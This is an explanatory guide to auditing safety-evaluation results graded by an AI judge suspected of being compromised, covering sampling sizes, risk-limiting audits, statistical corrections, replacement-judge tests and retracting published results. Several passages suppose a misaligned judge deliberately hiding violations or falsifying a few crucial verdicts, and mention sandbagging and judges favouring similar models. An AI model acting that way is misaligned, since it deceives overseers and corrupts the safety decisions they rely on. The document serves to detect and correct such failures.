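Suppose exactly 30 of the 970 are violations, so 940 are acceptable. The chance that the first response drawn is acceptable is 940/970. If it is, the chance for the next one is 939/969, and so on. The chance that a sample of *n* responses contains no violations is

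*P*(0) = (940/970) × (939/969) × … × ((941 − *n*)/(971 − *n*)).

The hypergeometric distribution applies here because the sample is drawn from a fixed collection without replacement. If there are 30 missed violations, the probability of finding none, *P*(0), is 5.1% for a sample of 90 and just under 5% for a sample of 91. With more than 30, it would be smaller. If people grade 91 randomly chosen responses and find no violations, they can rule out 30 or more missed violations with 95% confidence. Including the 30 flagged responses, they will have graded 121 of the 1,000.

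The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out. Here that is 3 ÷ (30/970), or 97, which is slightly too high because the sample is a noticeable share of the whole.

If people find one violation among the 91, the best estimate is that the judge missed about 11 violations and the total rate is 3.1%, still below the limit. But if the judge had missed 30, a sample of this size would contain one violation or none about 21% of the time, so the sample no longer confirms the result. If people find two violations, the estimated rate is 4.1%, and the chance of finding two or fewer if the judge had missed 30 is 45%.

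A developer that expects the judge to have missed a few violations should choose a larger sample from the start and allow for them. The last column of the table gives the chance of confirming the release if the judge missed only two violations, as the better judge in the example did.

| Violations allowed in the sample | Responses to grade | Chance of confirming a sound result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82% |
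| 1 | 143 | 98% |
| 2 | 188 | 100% |

These sample sizes are valid only if the developer picks one row before grading starts. Starting with 91, extending the sample to 143 after finding one violation, and extending it to 188 after finding another would give a bad result extra chances to pass. If the judge missed 30 violations, this procedure would wrongly confirm the release about 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%.

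People must grade many more responses when the margin is small. If they had confirmed only five of the 30 flags, they would need to rule out 45 missed violations, and a clean sample of 62 responses would be enough. If they had confirmed all 30, they would need a clean sample of 134. In an evaluation with 60 flags and 45 confirmed violations, as few as five missed violations would change the decision, so they would have to grade 423 of the 940 unflagged responses.

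All these calculations assume that the human graders are right. If they notice only 90% of the violations they read, the sample should be about 100 instead of 91.

The sample tests only whether these 1,000 responses contained fewer than 50 violations. That is usually what matters in a look-back, because the developer wants to know whether the original test would have had the same outcome with a sound judge. Estimating how often the model breaks the rule in general involves more uncertainty, because another 1,000 responses would contain a different number of violations.

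### Stopping rules from elections

Risk-limiting audits let election officials extend a sample without raising the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported outcome until the evidence is strong enough to confirm it or they have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

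*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out that checking a fixed share of the ballots does not achieve this. Regrading a fixed 5% of a judge's verdicts doesn't either. In the running example, 5% of the unflagged responses is 49, and if the judge had missed 30 violations, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 21% of the time. In an evaluation with 20,000 responses, 5% would usually be far more than necessary.

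Lindeman and Stark describe a simple rule that adapts easily to the example. It uses a running score, *T*, which starts at 1. People draw one unflagged response at a time, and the same response can be drawn more than once.

- If the response is acceptable, they multiply *T* by 1.027.
- If it is a violation, they multiply *T* by 0.162.
- If *T* reaches 20, they stop and confirm the release.
- If it never does, they grade all 970.

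Each multiplier is the probability of the observed result if 0.5% of the unflagged responses are violations, divided by its probability if 30 of the 970 are. For an acceptable response it is 0.995 ÷ (940/970), and for a violation it is 0.005 ÷ (30/970). If 30 are violations, the multiplier averages 1, so the expected value of *T* stays at 1 however long the audit runs. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses Ville's inequality, which implies that the chance of *T* ever reaching 20 in that case is at most 1 in 20. People can therefore check *T* after every response without raising that chance above 5%.

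With unrounded multipliers, the audit stops after 114 draws if it finds no violations, 184 if it finds one and 254 if it finds two. Even with no violations, it needs 23 more draws than the fixed sample of 91 because it allows sampling to continue. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give versions that never draw the same item twice and typically finish at least as quickly as older methods.

In a large election, the size of the audit depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of votes. California cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama's reported share was 61.1%. Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed the state's result with about 97 ballots. If his share had been 52%, the audit would have needed 3,860 ballots on average.

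A related method, the comparison audit, suits a ranking of two models tested on the same prompts. Each prompt is treated as a ballot. If the judge passes Model A's response and fails Model B's, A gets a vote. If it gives both the same verdict, neither gets a vote. Suppose A passed 50 more of 1,000 prompts than B, a margin of 5%. People draw prompts at random and regrade both responses. Under Lindeman and Stark's formula, with a 10% risk limit, they can confirm that A is ahead after 96 prompts (4.8/0.05) if they find no errors. Each error that overstated A's lead by one vote adds 28 prompts to the sample. Each error that gave A a vote that belonged to B adds 140, because that mistake should almost never happen if the scoring is sound.

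Such an audit also needs a complete, unaltered set of records. Election officials first list every batch of ballots and check that the total number of ballots matches the number of votes reported. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" if nobody can show that the ballots are intact. A developer should likewise check that its transcripts are complete and unaltered before drawing a sample.

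Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *GateAudit* (2026) applies risk-limiting audits to tests of AI agents. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges' verdicts with human labels for selected responses and lets evaluators stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers targeted tests in which the auditor uses each result to choose the next case.

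Graders who work in batches should finish the batch before deciding whether to stop. If they have sorted the responses by topic and stop halfway, the topics they graded first will count for too much.

### Correcting the rate with a reference set

A developer may have dozens of suspect evaluations and not enough people to sample each one. Another option is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a human-labelled reference set, and use the error equation to correct every rate the judge reported. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the corrected rate, *r*:

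Var(*r*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *p* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of responses in the evaluation, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable responses and violations in the reference set. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of *r*. Lee and colleagues also adjust each estimate slightly, which makes the interval more reliable when the counts are low.

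For the better judge in the example, with 1,000 acceptable responses and 100 violations in the reference set, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.0000291, 0.0000095 and 0.0000005. Three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the evaluation itself and nearly all the rest from specificity, so labelling more violations would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about 10 responses of each type first, then dividing the remaining work according to the judge's error rates. For a judge that makes few errors of either kind, the best ratio of acceptable responses to violations is roughly

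(1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)).

This comes to about 10 to 1 for the better judge.

Feng and colleagues use the same three terms to set a stricter pass mark, which limits the chance of approving an unsafe model to 5%. With this reference set, the reported rate would have to be below about 4.1% for the better judge and 1.9% for the worse one, instead of 5.45% and 2.95%. The reported 3% therefore still passes with the better judge and fails with the worse one.

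The reference set takes 1,100 labels, about as many as sampling nine evaluations at 121 grades each. Finding the violations to include can take far more work. If 2.2% of responses are violations, people would have to read about 4,500 random responses to find 100. In practice they take violations from other sources, which may not be the kinds the judge missed. People also have to label some responses from each new model, because the judge's error rates can differ between models.

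Correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches for a fixed number of human labels on randomly chosen responses, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of others. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for correction to help at all. With both at 95%, it helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, which excludes most safety tests. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of responses. None was accurate enough for correction to beat human labels alone, though some, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

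### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample from the evaluation, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from the rate the judge reported on the rest. If the judge graded *N* responses that people did not, and both graded another *n*, the estimate is

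*r* = (judge's rate on the *N* responses) − (judge's rate on the *n* − human rate on the *n*).

The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(*σ*ₑ²/*n* + *σ*ⱼ²/*N*) on either side of the estimate, where *σ*ₑ² is the variance of the difference between the judge's and human verdicts, and *σ*ⱼ² is the variance of the judge's verdicts. If the judge is accurate, *σ*ₑ² is small and the interval is narrow.

Suppose people grade 200 of the 1,000 responses at random. The judge flagged six of them, and people confirm four of the flags and find one violation the judge missed. The judge's rate in the sample is 3.0% and the human rate is 2.5%, so the judge overstated the rate by 0.5 points. The judge also flagged 24 of the other 800, or 3.0%. The estimated violation rate is therefore 3.0% − 0.5%, or 2.5%.

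The basic method gives too much weight to a poor judge, so, as *PPI++* (2023) notes, its intervals can be wider than those from human labels alone. The improved method multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, *λ*, chosen to minimize the variance. With a useless judge, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the example, *λ* is about 0.53. The table compares the results, but the limits are rough because the sample contains only five violations.

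| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | 2.5% | 0.3% to 4.7% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.5% | 0.4% to 4.6% |
| Version with the best weight | 2.5% | 0.8% to 4.2% |

The basic method barely improves on the human grades. The weighted version is as precise as about 340 human grades would be.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. Their proof assumes that the human-labelled responses are a random sample from the same evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that if the share of violations in the labelled set differs from that in the evaluation, prediction-powered inference becomes biased but the other correction doesn't. A developer that can have people grade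 a fresh random sample should therefore use prediction-powered inference, and one that has only an old reference set with extra violations should use the sensitivity and specificity correction.

Fiedler compared the methods on the two small models whose biology ranking a judge had reversed. In mathematics, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, a correction that used the same error rates for both models estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, estimated a difference of 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology, it ranked the models correctly but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead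 of 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7 points) excluded the true value. When the judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

### How many human labels a judge can save

No statistical method can get much information out of a poor judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail scores, a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most

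1/(1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, *ρ*² is at most one half. The judge can then at best halve the human labels, even if it grades an unlimited number of responses.

The proof assumes that people label a uniformly random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that nobody knows in advance which prompts the judge gets wrong. The condition on agreement makes most sense when judging a response is about as hard as producing it. If judging is much easier, the saving can be larger. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

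Dorner and colleagues tested older models on two benchmarks and found that the best possible saving was below a factor of two in every case but one, where the leading models of the time judged a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give its confidence as a probability helped slightly. Dividing the responses into groups and sampling from each group also avoids the assumption of uniform sampling, but it rarely beat ordinary grouped sampling by more than a factor of two when the models under test were among the best available.

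In the running example, both judges make somewhat fewer mistakes than the model, so the limit of two does not strictly apply. The better judge could reduce the labels needed by a factor of about 2.5, but the worse judge by a factor of only 1.3, so people would still have to do about three-quarters of the grading. A developer planning a look-back on a badly flawed judge should therefore expect nearly as much human work as if the judge had never graded anything.

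High agreement between a judge and human labelers isn't enough to show that the judge is useful. When only 2% of responses are violations, a judge that passes every response agrees with people 98% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

### What a random sample can miss

The limit on a random sample's error holds whatever caused the judge's mistakes. Even a judge that deliberately hid 30 violations could not evade a sample that people drew after it gave its verdicts. But the limit applies only to the number of violations, which is not always what matters.

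If a single severe failure would have stopped the release, the developer has to rule out even one. To do that with 95% confidence, people would have to grade 95% of the unflagged responses, or 922 of 970. Random sampling therefore saves almost no work, and a smaller sample would probably miss the falsifications if a misaligned judge had changed only a few crucial verdicts.

A low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 40 of the unflagged responses are long coding sessions, and the judge missed violations in 12 of them. The total is then 32 violations in 1,000, which is below the limit even though 30% of the coding sessions are violations. A random sample of 91 responses would include about four of these sessions and has a 30% chance of containing none of the 12 violations. Sampling the group separately works much better, because if people grade 21 of the 40 sessions and find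 no violations, they can rule out four or more violations in the group with 95% confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for the same problem when correcting a score by letting the judge's accuracy differ between groups of outputs.

Neither approach helps if someone has altered the transcripts that people read, or if the evaluation contained none of the inputs that a tampered judge gets wrong.

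People should also grade a sample of the responses whose existing grades are most likely to be wrong, or for which a wrong grade would do the most harm. This sample might include every response with the feature that triggers the flaw, every scenario that could reveal a severe failure, and any response on which two judges disagree. The compromised model must not choose the sample.

The simplest way to combine a targeted sample with a random one is to grade the targeted sample first, add any violations to the confirmed total, and draw the random sample from the remaining responses. The developer can't use the targeted sample to estimate an overall rate, because it contains more errors than usual. Even a clean targeted sample can't count towards the 91 random responses, because the flaw may lie somewhere the investigators didn't think to look.

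Suppose people grade 50 targeted responses and find six violations. The confirmed total rises from 20 to 26, and 920 unflagged responses remain. The random sample now has to rule out 24 missed violations instead of 30, so it needs 107 responses with no violations. If the targeted responses had contained no violations, it would need 87.

### What to check first and when to rerun

A developer with many suspect results should start with those where an hour of checking prevents the most harm. It can rank them by *wL*/*h*, where *w* is again the probability of a wrong decision, *L* is the loss from relying on one, and *h* is the hours the check takes. If a release decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $100 million and the check takes 60 hours, each hour prevents an expected loss of about $33,000. A comparison of writing styles with a 40% chance of being wrong, a $2,000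 loss and a 10-hour check comes to $80 an hour, so the developer should check the release decision first even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

These probabilities are guesses, but the order rarely depends on their exact values. The materiality test should come before the ranking because it takes minutes and can remove many results from the list. Decisions still in force should rank above those about models the developer has already withdrawn, unless people still rely on the old results.

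Investigating an old result can cost more than running the evaluation again. If the investigation doesn't clear the result, the developer pays for the rerun as well. Investigating first therefore saves money on average only if it costs less than the price of a rerun multiplied by the chance of clearing the result. For example, an investigation that takes eight hours of staff time at $50 an hour costs $400. If it has a 70% chance of clearing the result, it is worthwhile only when a rerun would cost more than about $570. Short benchmarks with an answer key, and even the tool-use test described earlier, cost less than that to rerun, so the developer should usually repair the pipeline and rerun them without investigating whether the old score was right.

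When people have to do the grading, however, sampling first can save a lot of time. At half an hour per response, regrading all 970 unflagged responses takes 485 hours, while grading a sample of 91 takes about 46. If the sample fails to confirm the result, its grades still count towards the full regrade, so sampling first adds almost no work. Going straight to the full regrade makes sense only if the judge is almost certain to fail or the developer needs a corrected verdict for every response.

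A rerun also produces a slightly different score by chance. If a model breaks a rule 3% of the time, the rates measured in two runs of 1,000 responses will differ by up to 1.5 percentage points in about 95% of cases. A new rate of 4% would therefore not show that the old rate of 3% was wrong. Regrading the stored responses avoids this problem, because any difference then comes from the grading.

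## Replacing the judge and correcting published results

People can regrade enough responses to settle the most important decisions, but a developer that runs hundreds of evaluations a year will soon need an AI judge again. To find out whether a new judge is reliable, the developer has to compare its verdicts with something the compromised model had no part in making.

### Rebuilding the reference set

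Human labels are a poor reference if the labelers were looking at a model's draft. Reviews of machine-learning papers give some idea of the risk. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the newest models often take a paper's supposed weaknesses from its appendix, which mostly holds supporting detail. After those models came out, the share of human reviewers' criticisms drawn from appendices rose from 8.4% to 27.6%, probably because reviewers were borrowing the models' criticisms.

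Telling human graders not to use AI may not be enough. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, organisers compared a policy that prohibited AI-written reviews with a more permissive one. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a detection program classed only 52% of reviews as human-written under the stricter policy, compared with 37% under the more permissive one. The detector makes mistakes, but a developer would be wise to have its graders work on a system without an AI assistant.

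Graders also shouldn't know what the judge decided. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, had people label 500 responses without knowing the judge's label, the model's name or whether the safeguard was on. The graders called 186 responses unsafe, and the judge had flagged 183 of those, a sensitivity of 98%. Of the 314 they called safe, the judge had passed 271, a specificity of 86%. With that specificity, a model that never broke the rules would still be given a violation rate of about 14%.

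Graders disagree less on tasks with a known answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three AI judges to check reviews of scientific papers. When the judges had a list of errors the researchers had planted and only had to decide whether a review mentioned them, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they had to decide without a list whether other criticisms were valid, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.58.

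A developer can plant violations in the same way, by inserting an unapproved action into a clean transcript. It should also plant omissions, such as a deleted request for approval. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Seven errors escaped every system, and Litvak had created all seven by removing information.

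Test items written before the compromised model existed are another good source, if a stored hash or an outside copy shows that nobody has edited them since. Private items are better than public ones, because a new judge may have learned the public answers in training and could then pass its test without being able to grade anything new. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of tasks or solutions from a coding benchmark published in 2024.

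### Acceptance tests for a new judge

High agreement with human graders is not enough to accept a judge. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a judge agreed with a human grader about safety risk on 72% of 54 outputs but caught none of the 11 risky ones.

Consistency isn't enough either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, yet were strongly influenced by the order of the responses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that reversing the order changed 14.7% of the verdicts even for MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges.

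A better acceptance test measures false alarms and missed violations separately. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, tested 21 judges this way. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or breaking off mid-answer. The judges had been raising so many false alarms that staff could not find the real problems. A second model re-examined 140,000 reported failures and could not confirm 94% of them.

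The team built two sets of cases. The first had 2,482 difficult prompts with ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team used to measure how often each judge raised a flag. The second had 570 responses with blatant failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. Judges for the most critical failures, including those affecting student safety, had to catch every blatant failure in their set. The team rejected one version of the safety judge because it did not flag a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's obvious distress. Among the versions that passed this test and a review of their rubrics, the team preferred the one that raised the fewest flags.

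After the team changed the rubrics, models and voting rules, flags on the first set fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. All 21 judges caught every case in the second set. But a judge that catches 12 out of 12 cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%, and one that catches 79 out of 79 could have a sensitivity as low as 95.4%. To show a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence, a judge would have to catch about 370 cases without missing any.

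A developer replacing a compromised judge should change several parts of this procedure:

- **Selecting the severe cases.** For most kinds of failure, MagicSchool kept a case only if AI judges agreed with people that it was a failure. This would remove exactly the cases that expose a shared blind spot. The team did not apply this filter to the student-safety cases, which it wrote largely by hand.
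- **Choosing whose responses to grade.** Twelve of the 21 final judges ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had also written all the responses in the first set. Some of the fall in flags could be leniency towards its own work.
- **Combining verdicts.** Many of the judges ran up to five times on each case and raised a flag only if every run did. If a single run catches a borderline violation 80% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this loss because their judges work alongside other safeguards, but it is a bad trade if the old judge's fault was missing violations.
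- **Keeping some cases back.** MagicSchool tuned its judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report their flag rates, so the rates on new cases may be higher.

In *RUBRICWORLD*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) use fresh cases for every acceptance check. Their system revises a rubric, grades the same answers before and after, and counts corrected errors separately from new ones. Suppose a judge was right on 80 of 100 cases, and its replacement fixes six of the 20 errors but gets two of the other 80 cases wrong. Accuracy rises to 84%, but that figure alone doesn't show that 14 of the original errors remain. Pu and colleagues accept a revision only if they are confident that it fixes at least 80% of the targeted errors and overturns no more than 8% of the correct decisions they check.

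Once a judge has passed, a named person should approve its use, as in a measurement laboratory, and the developer should lock the judge to that exact version. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a supplier had upgraded one judge, although the products being graded had not become worse.

### Correlated errors and panels of judges

A new judge can pass these tests and still miss many of the violations the old one missed, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

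*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend and showed how it affects grading. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so the paper measured similarity beyond what accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Keeping the judge's own model off a leaderboard therefore doesn't remove the bias.

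Using several judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. However large the panel, this number can't exceed 1/*ρ*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula to measure several panels.

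| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The judges in the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, but they made the same errors at 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

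The equivalent number of judges measures independence and doesn't predict accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that the mixed panel of 11 was more independent than the three leading models but slightly less accurate on the main benchmark, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

In December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues published a study of reviews that eight models from different families wrote for 1,404 conference papers. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the panel agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight models failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses people had found. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings, so judges on a panel should grade separately. Human reviewers can be wrong too, and the main measure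 of omissions did not credit the models for problems that only the models had noticed.

Panels are more useful for finding possible violations than for voting on them. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. A majority vote would have discarded any error that only one system found. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which increase as a panel gets larger, so people would still have to check what the panel flagged.

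A judge from a different vendor may still not be independent, because its model may have learned from the compromised model's outputs, or both may have learned from a third model. Li and colleagues found that a judge also favoured new models trained on data from a model derived from that judge. Since vendors rarely disclose their training data, the developer has to test for shared errors directly.

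The most useful cases for testing a new judge are violations that people found and the old judge missed. Suppose a reference set contains 100 violations, of which the old judge missed 60 and the new judge catches 80. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the new judge should catch about 48 of the 60. If all 20 of its misses are among those 60, it catches only 40. Its overall sensitivity is 80% either way, so the developer should use the result on these 60 to decide whether it is good enough for the look-back. If the new judge is a descendant of the compromised model, it also needs the tests for inherited flaws.

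### Linking old and new scores

A developer that has kept its old outputs can regrade them with the new judge. If only the old scores remain, the developer can convert them to the new judge's scale. To work out the conversion, it has both judges grade the same set of outputs, so that any difference in the scores comes from the judges.

If each judge's sensitivity and specificity are constant, its reported rate is a straight-line function of the true rate. The new judge's rate is therefore also a straight-line function of the old judge's rate, and two groups of outputs with different violation rates are enough to estimate the line. Suppose both judges grade 1,000 outputs from each of two models:

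| | Flagged by old judge | Flagged by new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Model Q | 4.9% | 9.9% |

From Model P to Model Q, the old judge's rate rises by 3.1 points and the new judge's by 7.1, so the slope is about 2.29. An old score of 3.0% converts to 2.8 + 2.29 × (3.0 − 1.8), or about 5.5%.

These figures fit the running example, in which the old judge has a sensitivity of 0.40 and the new one 0.90, both with a specificity of 0.99. The release limit of 5% corresponds to 5.45% on the new judge's scale, so the old result narrowly fails once converted. But the common set has so few flags that the conversion is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, before counting chance variation in the old score. The developer therefore can't tell from the conversion whether the model should have passed.

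Adding a third model to the common set tests the conversion. If its scores are far from the line, the judges' errors probably vary between models and the conversion isn't reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a stable ratio between human and AI scores on most measures, which would allow a simple correction, but the ratio depended on the measure and the subject area. The judges differed most from people on safety.

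The developer should not link the scores at all if the old judge could barely distinguish violations from acceptable responses. Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09 on one model's answers in Fiedler's experiment. Converting its scores to the scale of a judge with a *J* of 0.89 would multiply every chance error by about ten. A link is also unjustified in these cases:

- The rubric or test items changed along with the judge, so the two scores measure different things.
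- The old score is far outside the range of the common set.
- Someone tampered with the old judge, or it may have falsified particular verdicts, so its errors on the common set reveal little about its errors elsewhere.

A change in the scoring code can also be mistaken for a change of judge. In one experiment, the code recorded a vote for the first response whenever it could not read a judge's opening verdict. Yang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had not saved the judges' raw replies, so they could not tell how much this had affected the scores.

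If the old and new scores can't be validly linked, the developer should start a new series and show the break. The research group Epoch AI did this after it upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that models had partly memorised. The upgrade raised scores significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The group re-tested key models, gave the new version its own number and left older results off the default graph.

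### Marking, revising and withdrawing results

The developer should mark a published result as soon as it joins the suspect set, even if the correct figure is still unknown. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" at the top of its page but keeps the scores available. After investigating, the developer should revise the result if it can calculate a better one, and withdraw it if the evidence no longer supports any useful figure.

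OpenAI revised its monitorability evaluations in April 2026, although the cause was a statistical method and not a compromised model. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from information such as its written reasoning. In some of the tests, OpenAI changes something in a problem and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original method kept every problem on which the change seemed to have the expected effect. A change with no real effect will still seem to have one about half the time by chance, so many of the problems it kept contained nothing for a monitor to detect.

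The new method uses 18 of the 30 samples taken under each condition to decide whether to keep a problem and the other 12 to measure monitorability, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the measurement from the second. On a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run. That apparent fall came from noise, and under the new method too few problems qualified for OpenAI to report a figure for that period.

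OpenAI also used the new method to add monitorability results to the existing system cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, so readers can compare these models with later ones. If OpenAI had corrected only its future reports, readers could have mistaken a change in method for a change in the models.

OpenAI's decision to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 is closer to a withdrawal. The benchmark has 500 tasks from real software projects, and three experts had reviewed each one before its release. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name missing from the instructions. About 82 tasks were therefore flawed, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

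Models had already seen some of the solutions in training, so repairing the tests would not have been enough. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Neither problem came from a compromised model, since people had written the tests and the solutions were public.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

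The audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a useful model for checking a replacement before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how five engineers examined each suspect task and formed their own opinions before seeing the AI analysis. They judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, compared with 200 in a review done mostly by AI agents. But they saw only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could not have found broken tasks that the filter missed.

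### Reopening decisions

A correction on a web page may not reach the people who relied on the old result. The developer should use its lineage records to identify them and contact them directly, including any outside evaluators who reused the rubric and teams that trained models on the judge's verdicts. The notice should give the cause, the old and corrected figures, and the decision at stake. In the running example, it could read:

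> The 3% violation rate we reported for this model came from a judge that missed about 60% of violations. Our corrected estimate is 5.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 8.5%. The limit for release was 5%, so we are reviewing the decision to release the model.

Someone who did not make the original decision should lead that review. They might add a safeguard, restrict the model while people grade more responses, or keep it available if other evidence is strong enough. If the old judge raised too many false alarms, the review should also cover models that the developer held back or restricted unnecessarily.

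It is not always obvious whether a flawed benchmark's scores are too high or too low. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Tests that rejected correct solutions made models look less capable than they were, while memorised solutions made them look more capable. A decision that relied on a low score is worth reviewing, even though many scores were probably too high. In its announcement, OpenAI told other developers to stop using the benchmark but did not mention reopening any of its own decisions.
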